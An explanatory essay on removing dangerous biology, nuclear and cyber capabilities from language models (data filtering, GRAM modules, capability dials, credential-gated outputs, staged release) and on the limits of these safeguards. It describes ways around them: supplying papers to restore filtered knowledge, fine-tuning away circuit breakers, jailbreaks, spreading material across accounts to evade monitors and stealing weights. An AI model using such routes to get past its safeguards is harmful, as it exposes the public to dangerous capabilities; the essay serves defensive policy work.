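A user can give a model knowledge that its developer filtered out. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

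This was an easy test because the passage contained the answer. The result shows that a filtered model can still understand text about dangerous biology. The experiment did not test whether the model could turn fifty papers into a workable plan, which is much harder. A model that learned virology in training has seen the same facts in many contexts, and a few pages in a prompt may not make up for that.

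A model with a search tool can find the passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project, in which the model would save the user the work of finding, understanding and combining many sources.

They also tried circuit breaking, which trains small add-ons to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous text while leaving its processing of harmless text alone. This made it harder to get answers to the biology questions, even when the model was given the abstract. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking when it was the only defence, and no defence withstood fine-tuning on biology combined with the abstracts. Circuit breaking is therefore more useful on a hosted model, which outsiders usually cannot fine-tune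 freely. Even there, a virologist who uploads a paper on the blocked subject would presumably get poor help with it.

In a post about GRAM on the forum LessWrong, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues answer that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users supply and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. This is an advantage because a user who first has to teach the model virology must send a lot of material, while one innocent-looking sentence may be enough to get help from a fully trained model.

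But the monitor is another classifier, so it also has difficulty distinguishing legitimate from harmful uses of dual-use material. Vaccine researchers upload virology papers too, and an attacker can spread the material over several accounts. The reply does not apply to open-weight models, because nobody monitors them.

A filtered model can still use information it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could take advantage of this by connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Those users would get access to much of the knowledge that was filtered out, and the provider wouldn't need a second model.

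### Working out what the training left out

A strong enough model might reconstruct missing knowledge from what remains. Roland and colleagues reply that a developer is still at least as well off removing the knowledge, because the model then needs more computation to get the same result. That is probably true, but the size of the difference matters, because an extra $50 would deter few attackers, while an extra $5 million would deter most. Monitoring also helps less in this case, because the user does not have to supply anything unusual. The developer would have to watch the model's reasoning and answers instead.

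The experiments on filtering and GRAM provide little evidence about whether a strong model could work out a missing fact, because they used small models and mainly tested recall. The models that O'Brien and colleagues used also had no formal training in following instructions and answered only single questions. Neither group gave a strong model the time, tools and repeated attempts it would need.

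A better test would omit one subject from the training data of a model that is good at research, then question the model on that subject while giving it increasing amounts of computing time. If its answers approached those of an unfiltered model, the researchers could calculate how much more computing time an attacker would need because of the omission.

The risk probably differs by subject. With software, a model can check a guess within seconds by running the program. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the two Astra models tested guesses this way to work out how unfamiliar services behaved, and built the tools they needed, although they presumably already knew a lot about security.

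Many facts about viruses are accidents of evolution, so a model cannot work out by reasoning alone which mutation helps a particular virus spread. Someone has to do the experiment or train a specialised model on existing measurements. In nuclear physics, a model can derive much from the equations in general textbooks, but it also needs measured quantities, such as how readily a material absorbs neutrons. These are reasons to expect that models can reconstruct nuclear physics more easily than virology, but the experiments above did not compare the two.

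### Combining several restrictions

A developer might have to remove virology, chemistry and hacking capabilities from the public version of a model at the same time. Testing each restriction separately does not show the combined effect of all of them.

The most direct evidence comes from work on least-privilege language models. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models that use only as much of their internal computation as a request needs. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as how risky it looks. An allocator uses those signals, and possibly the user's role, to choose a level of privilege. An enforcer then limits the model's computation to that level.

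To make this possible, Rauba and colleagues rewrite a table of the model's weights as a sum of simpler pieces in a fixed order:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here g is the privilege level, each BA is one piece, and W(g) is the table the model uses. If there are 1,000 pieces, a level of 1,000 gives the full table and a level of 600 drops the last 400 pieces. Cutting pieces from a finished model without further training can make its performance collapse, so each fine-tuning step trains the model at both the full level and a randomly chosen lower level. The operator can raise the level again at any time, because the full weights stay on the server.

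Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, turned this into a way to give different users different abilities. They put separate dials on 84 parts of the model Qwen3-1.7B, each with ten levels. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in turn, they searched for settings that lowered the model's score on WMDP questions but spared ordinary subjects. To combine two restrictions, the system takes the lower of the two levels on every dial. They used half of the questions for the search and kept the other half for the final measurement, which gave these results:

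| Percentage points lost | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Hazardous cyber | Related subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology restriction | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | +9% |
| Chemistry restriction | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | +10% |
| Cyber restriction | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | +12% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | +37% |

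(A negative number means that the score rose. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the distant ones include philosophy and US history. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.)

The restrictions removed little. The biology restriction took away less than a tenth of the full model's 40.1-point margin above guessing on hazardous biology. The restrictions were also not selective, since the cyber restriction lowered the biology and chemistry scores but not the cyber score. Some of this is noise, because one point in chemistry is only about two questions, but in the table the three capabilities do not look separate enough for a developer to switch off one at a time.

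The results looked much better on the questions used to choose the method's settings. On those questions, the chemistry restriction removed 16.0 points instead of 5.3, and the cyber restriction removed 3.4 instead of none. A developer that reports how much it has removed should therefore test on questions that were not used to choose the settings.

Restrictions mostly remained as effective when combined. Vanagas and colleagues made 180 comparisons between a combined restriction and one of the single restrictions in it. In 145 of them, the combination suppressed the field at least as much as the single restriction did. In the other 35, it suppressed the field less, by at most 2.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

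Useful performance held up less well. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single restriction changed the exam score on distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. Even the single restrictions raised that model's perplexity by more than the study's 10% limit, so they were harmless only when measured by exam scores.

Such a loss can happen because an exam score doesn't show how close the model came to a mistake. Suppose the model rates the right answer 1.0 higher than the top-rated wrong one, and each restriction reduces this margin by 0.6. With one restriction, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly, but with two it is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If every question were like this, either restriction alone would leave the exam score unchanged, while both together would reduce it to zero. Vanagas and colleagues prove that, for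 this reason, a developer cannot use the separate losses to calculate a useful limit on the combined loss. It has to test each combination it plans to offer.

A second restriction weakens the model further, so it loses hazardous answers along with useful ones. This helps explain why the suppression persisted.

GRAM's results are more encouraging, because deleting all four modules or switching them all on did little harm. GRAM separates the subjects during training, whereas Vanagas and colleagues had to find settings in a model that had already mixed them. The damage may come from restricting a model after training rather than from combining restrictions. But Roland and colleagues measured average prediction error, which could stay almost the same while some narrow margins disappeared. GRAM needs to be tested on questions or practical tasks before anyone assumes it avoids the problem.

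Users can also combine their access. If one customer has access to biology capabilities but not chemistry, and another has the reverse, together they have both. Vanagas and colleagues therefore argue that a developer should check what a group could do by pooling the answers its members receive, as well as what each member can do alone.

### Ranking virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity

Virology looks the most separable, with moderately good evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models that held up well against fine-tuning and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. GRAM's results also support separability. Vanagas and colleagues found only small effects for biology, but their method works on finished models, so their results are weaker evidence against filtering. It is less clear how much medical researchers would lose if their work is close to the removed material.

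Nuclear physics probably comes next, but the evidence is weak. Its specialist literature is fairly distinct, and Roland and colleagues were able to put it in a module. However, they measured only text prediction, and their main scores average it with the other subjects. Nuclear physics ranks below virology because a model could work out more of it from general physics and mathematics. A direct comparison could easily reverse the order.

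Cybersecurity looks the least separable. There is fairly good evidence that hacking ability rises with general programming ability, but very little on what happens when someone tries to remove hacking ability. The GRAM experiments used research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems as their cybersecurity text. In one sample sentence, deleting the cybersecurity module mainly affected predictions of words such as "attack" and "misclassify". A model that predicts such papers badly can still be good at finding flaws in code. The core of the 800-million-parameter model also learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code, 60 times as much as the cybersecurity text.

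Vanagas and colleagues investigated why cyber was harder to suppress. When they turned down one dial at a time, the stronger changes had on average only 36% as much effect on cyber as on biology and chemistry. But the model had answered only 43% of the cyber questions correctly before the changes, compared with 68% in biology, so its cyber score had less room to fall. On matched sets of questions that the model had answered correctly, the changes affected cyber and biology about equally, and chemistry was unusually easy to suppress. The researchers also found no clear sign that cyber overlapped more broadly with general subjects, but they have not yet compared it with programming, which would be a more relevant test.

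These were multiple-choice questions put to a small model, so they too measured knowledge about hacking more than the ability to do it. Cybersecurity ranks last mainly because of how models seem to acquire the skill. If a developer removed exploit-writing from a model that was good at it without making the model worse at debugging programs, cybersecurity would have to move up the ranking.

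## How capability removal would fit into a release policy

Developers already test their models, compare the results with thresholds, vet some customers, release in stages and monitor use. Capability removal would add a step, so far only proposed, in which they choose which capabilities each group of customers can access. Developers would still need the other safeguards, because they may be able to remove virology capabilities fairly cleanly but not hacking capabilities.

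Suppose a developer trains a general model with GRAM and gives it the four modules that Roland and colleagues used: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. These can be combined into sixteen profiles. The developer wants to serve the public, a vetted security firm and a vetted virology laboratory. Specialised code represents a niche or private body of software, which a developer might isolate to keep it confidential. Here, the software belongs to a bank that the security firm protects.

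### Testing the model and choosing profiles

The developer first tests the model with every module on and its safeguards off, to find the most an attacker could get from it. Companies already test ordinary models this way. The new step is to repeat the tests with modules off and try hard to recover the missing knowledge, for example by uploading research papers.

Next, the developer compares the results with its thresholds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers this step. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, and to leave a safety margin in case tests understate a model's ability or a safeguard fails.

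Suppose the developer scores each dangerous ability from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50 and a margin of 10. A version of the model that scores below 40 on an ability needs no further safeguards for that ability.

| Invented test scores | All modules on | All modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 72 | 31 |
| Nuclear physics | 58 | 44 |
| Cybersecurity | 80 | 66 |

With its modules off, the model is safe enough in virology, so the developer can loosen the virology classifier and refuse fewer biology students. Its nuclear physics capability falls below the threshold but stays within the margin, so the developer keeps that classifier. Its cybersecurity capability is still well above the threshold, as one would expect if much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which the core has to learn. The public version therefore needs the same cyber safeguards as it would without modules.

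The developer can now match profiles to customers:

| Module | Public | Security firm | Virology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Off | Off | On |
| Cybersecurity | Off | On | Off |
| Nuclear physics | Off | Off | Off |
| Specialised code | Off | On | Off |

Only three of the sixteen profiles are in use. The security firm has passed its checks but does not need virology, so the developer keeps that module off under the principle of least privilege. None of the three groups needs nuclear physics, although the developer might keep the module in case a national laboratory applies later.

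One copy of the model can serve all three groups. With separately trained models, the developer would have to run a whole copy for a laboratory that may send only a few requests a day.

### Linking credentials to categories of output

A profile is still a fairly coarse control, because everyone at the laboratory gets the whole virology module. In 2025, Wybitul proposed a finer control, in which users' verified credentials determine which categories of output they can receive.

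The developer and experts in each field would first draw up the categories, each with a subject and a level of risk. They could start from existing lists, such as laboratory biosafety levels. But those lists mostly rank whole organisms, so the experts would have to divide the work with each organism into parts. For a dangerous pathogen, these might include obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating special equipment. The experts would then judge how often the knowledge for each part serves harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it lists the ingredients of some weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

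Users would have to pass a specific check to access each restricted category. For moderate risks, the developer could use a commercial identity service, which costs less than $2 per person and leaves a record for investigators. For high risks, it could ask for an existing government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

When the model starts to answer, the system identifies the category and looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the required credential, the system refuses and tells them which check to complete. If the category is unclear, the system can keep a fuller record and review the answer before sending it. In the same laboratory, a technician without a biosafety certificate and a colleague with one could therefore get different answers to the same question.

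Wybitul considers three ways to identify the category, including training a separate model for each category and using a classifier. Separate models are secure but impractical, because a developer might need dozens. A classifier is the most practical choice, but it is often smaller than the main model, and an attacker may be able to fool it by disguising a request.

The most unusual option is Wybitul's, which is still theoretical. The model would activate expert modules whenever it needed their knowledge. A program outside the model would detect when the virology module was active and check the user's authorisation. A user who tricked the model into leaving the module off would avoid the check but would not get the virology knowledge. With GRAM, by contrast, the developer decides which modules are on before the request arrives.

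The scheme's burden on users depends on what it restricts. If the developer asks for credentials only when the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. If the developer also asks for them when the model would currently answer, the scheme makes attacks harder but adds work for everyone else.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. That average probably understates the burden on biologists and doctors, who would face the checks far more often than other people. The scheme would also link people's identities to their questions, and some countries do not issue the necessary certificates. Wybitul suggests privacy safeguards for the records and manual approval for researchers who cannot get a certificate.

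The access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI already work a little like this, because approval gives users access to broad categories of security work. Wybitul's categories would be much narrower.

### Releasing in stages and withdrawing access

The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical staged release as starting with a small, closely monitored group. The developer then adds verified commercial customers, researchers with suitable credentials and eventually the public.

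With capability profiles, the developer could release each version on its own schedule. It would need evidence that the missing knowledge stays missing and that the cyber safeguards hold before widening access to the public version, and evidence that its vetting works before giving the virology module to more laboratories. If the public version did well, it could come out before most laboratories had their version, whereas Project Glasswing initially gave the model only to vetted organisations.

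The developer would keep monitoring both versions. On vetted accounts, it could look for logins from unexpected places or unusual patterns of requests, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. For the public version, it could use monitoring methods listed in the European Commission's code, such as searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or rewarding people who report problems. For example, it could offer a reward to anyone who gets detailed virology from the model with its module off. A successful claim would show that the core had learned more than the tests suggested.

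Developers can decide in advance what would make them widen access. In the version of its policy that METR compares with others, Anthropic commits to specifying beforehand what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted risk. In the example, the developer might give ten more laboratories access after three months without a serious incident.

If the laboratory's requests became suspicious, the developer could turn off the laboratory's virology module while investigating. The laboratory would keep the general model for its other work.

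Capability removal would be much narrower than the US government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, because the administration lifted its restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. But removable modules would probably not have solved the problem in June, because the reported bypass relied on Fable 5's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Much of that skill would probably have been in the model's core, which could not be switched off.

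### Four ways to reach the ability

The value of each safeguard depends on how the attacker tries to reach the ability. In the table, "removal" means leaving a module off.

| Safeguard | Public user tries a jailbreak | Thief takes over a vetted account | Vetted user turns malicious | Thief copies the full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Strong, if the module held the knowledge | None for modules the account has | None for modules the account has | None |
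| Refusals and classifiers | Partial | Weaker, because vetted users need them loosened | Weaker, for the same reason | None that a skilled thief could not remove |
| Account checks | Little | Security keys and approved internet addresses can help | Initial vetting may help | None |
| Monitoring | Can catch repeated attempts | Can catch unusual logins and requests | Difficult if misuse looks like normal work | None after the theft |
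| Security of the weights | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | The main protection |

Removal helps most against jailbreaks. A prompt can get past the model's refusals, but it cannot turn on a module, because software outside the model controls that. In the example, someone who jailbreaks the public version gets answers from a model that scores 31 in virology instead of 72. The attacker can still supply some of the missing knowledge, and the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in cybersecurity, where the core alone scores 66.

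A thief who takes over the laboratory's account can use the virology module without a jailbreak, because it is already on. Removal limits the damage only by keeping the thief from using the cybersecurity and nuclear physics modules, which the account does not include. For the virology module, the developer has to rely on account security and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring customers with extra access to follow good security practices, which would make such a theft less likely.

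A malicious employee of the laboratory is harder to detect than a thief, because the employee has a valid security key, works from an approved address and has a good reason to ask about viruses. The developer may notice a change in the employee's requests, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts that less detailed monitoring may be better suited to customers who do sensitive or classified work. Wybitul's identity checks would leave a record that could deter some employees and help investigators after an attack.

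Removal offers no protection if someone steals the full weights. The thief can turn on every module without training anything, which in Roland and colleagues' tests restored the removed ability to the level of an ordinary model. The developer's classifiers and account checks would not protect the stolen copy either, because they run on the developer's servers. The thief could also train away the model's refusals.

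A developer could reduce this risk by storing the modules on different machines from the core. A thief who broke into the public servers would then get only the core. However, the developer could no longer serve every group from the same machines, so it would lose some of the savings that make GRAM attractive.

### Deleting modules before publishing the weights

The developer could also publish an open-weight model. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules first, so that people who download the model get only its general abilities. A newsletter from AE Studio, the company where most of GRAM's developers work, reports an argument for using this approach to build the world's most capable open-weight model in the United States, ahead of Chinese models.

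Deletion would protect a published model much better than refusals, which users can train away, but it would not stop someone from teaching the model virology again. The newsletter emphasises that the removal withstood retraining, but the researchers tried only a small attack. Once a model is public, attackers have unlimited time and can use far more text. If one succeeds, they can share the retrained model with everyone else.

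The core would also need to pass in every dangerous subject, after much stronger attacks, before the developer could safely publish it. In the example, the core passes in virology but still scores 66 in cybersecurity, so publishing it would put a dangerous hacking ability beyond the developer's control, with no reliable classifier to block misuse.

Publishing the core while keeping the modules for vetted customers creates another risk. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each module had 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the size of the model. If someone stole and leaked the virology module, anyone with the published core could probably combine the two. The developer would therefore have to guard the modules for as long as people used that core. It could avoid this by destroying them, but then it would have nothing to offer the laboratory. Filtering the training data would also have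 been a simpler way to get the same published model.

### What removal would cost

GRAM uses less computing power than training a separate model for each profile, but the developer has to label its training data by subject, and some documents do not clearly belong to one. If the developer labels papers on vaccine design as virology, doctors who use the public version lose some of that knowledge. If it labels them as general science, the core learns the material, and anyone who jailbreaks the model can get it. The developer would generally have to retrain the model to correct such a decision after release.

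Testing also takes longer with more profiles. The developer has to test each profile it offers, because restrictions that each look harmless can damage the model when combined. If each profile takes two weeks, testing three in turn takes six weeks, and testing all 16 takes 32 weeks. Open-weight models may catch up in that time. The developer could run the tests in parallel, but that would require more staff and computing power. Ten modules would allow 1,024 profiles, so the developer would probably offer only a few.

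A single round of tests would not be enough for a model that keeps learning after release. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that such a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. The model could also learn it from documents users supply. The developer would then have to test the public version repeatedly or prevent it from learning about the restricted subjects.

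The hardest decision is which subjects to isolate, and the developer has to make it before training. Suppose the developer does not isolate chemistry, and tests of the finished model reveal a dangerous ability in it. There is no chemistry module to turn off, because the knowledge is in the core. A LoRA adapter would not help, since it can add an ability for some customers but does not remove one from the core. The developer would have to use a classifier or unlearning until it could train another model.

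Better forecasts would help. Developers who sign the European Commission's code agree to estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk level that any of their existing models has reached. A developer that expected its next model to become dangerous in chemistry could give it a chemistry module from the start, but this would not help with an ability that nobody had predicted.

### Industry frameworks and the EU code

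Published frameworks support staged access more clearly than capability removal. Developers who sign the European Commission's code commit to appropriate safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. The code lists data filtering and staged access as examples, so a developer can comply without using either.

The examples of staged access are specific: limiting a hosted model to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. The example of data filtering is removing text that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as giving reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. It does not include removing dangerous knowledge, although the general wording would allow it.

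The code's introduction comes closer to endorsing capability removal. It encourages targeted methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledges that these take more technical effort than less targeted ones.

If the developer in the example signed the code, it would have to report on all three versions to the EU's AI Office, including how their risks and safeguards differed. For each risk, it would generally also have to give independent evaluators the most capable version on the market and a matching version with the fewest safeguards. For virology, the evaluators would get a version with the virology module on, so they would need careful vetting.

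The Frontier Model Forum lists data filtering as a current method but warns that removing all dual-use material would make models much less useful in science, medicine and security. It also warns that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous. It treats both unlearning and distilling specialised models that lack certain abilities as exploratory. Developers currently rely more on safeguards applied after training because they can implement and assess these more reliably.

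METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' safety policies shows the same preference. Among the safeguards it quotes for deployed models, only Amazon's include a measure for training data, a review to "identify and redact data that could give rise to unsafe behaviors". Magic, which develops coding models, aims to "disable dangerous capabilities" once it detects them, but its two examples are refusal training and output monitoring. Microsoft mentions releasing a model to trusted users first, and Google DeepMind mentions user verification. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, allows fewer safeguards for trusted users if other controls provide equal assurance.

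None of these passages commits a developer to removing a dangerous ability from a model's weights. Some of the policies have changed since, and the comparison does not include Chinese developers. OpenAI and Tencent have used related methods on single models, but neither is known to have made this a standing commitment. Anthropic, which helped develop GRAM, describes the method's results as preliminary and has not committed to using it.
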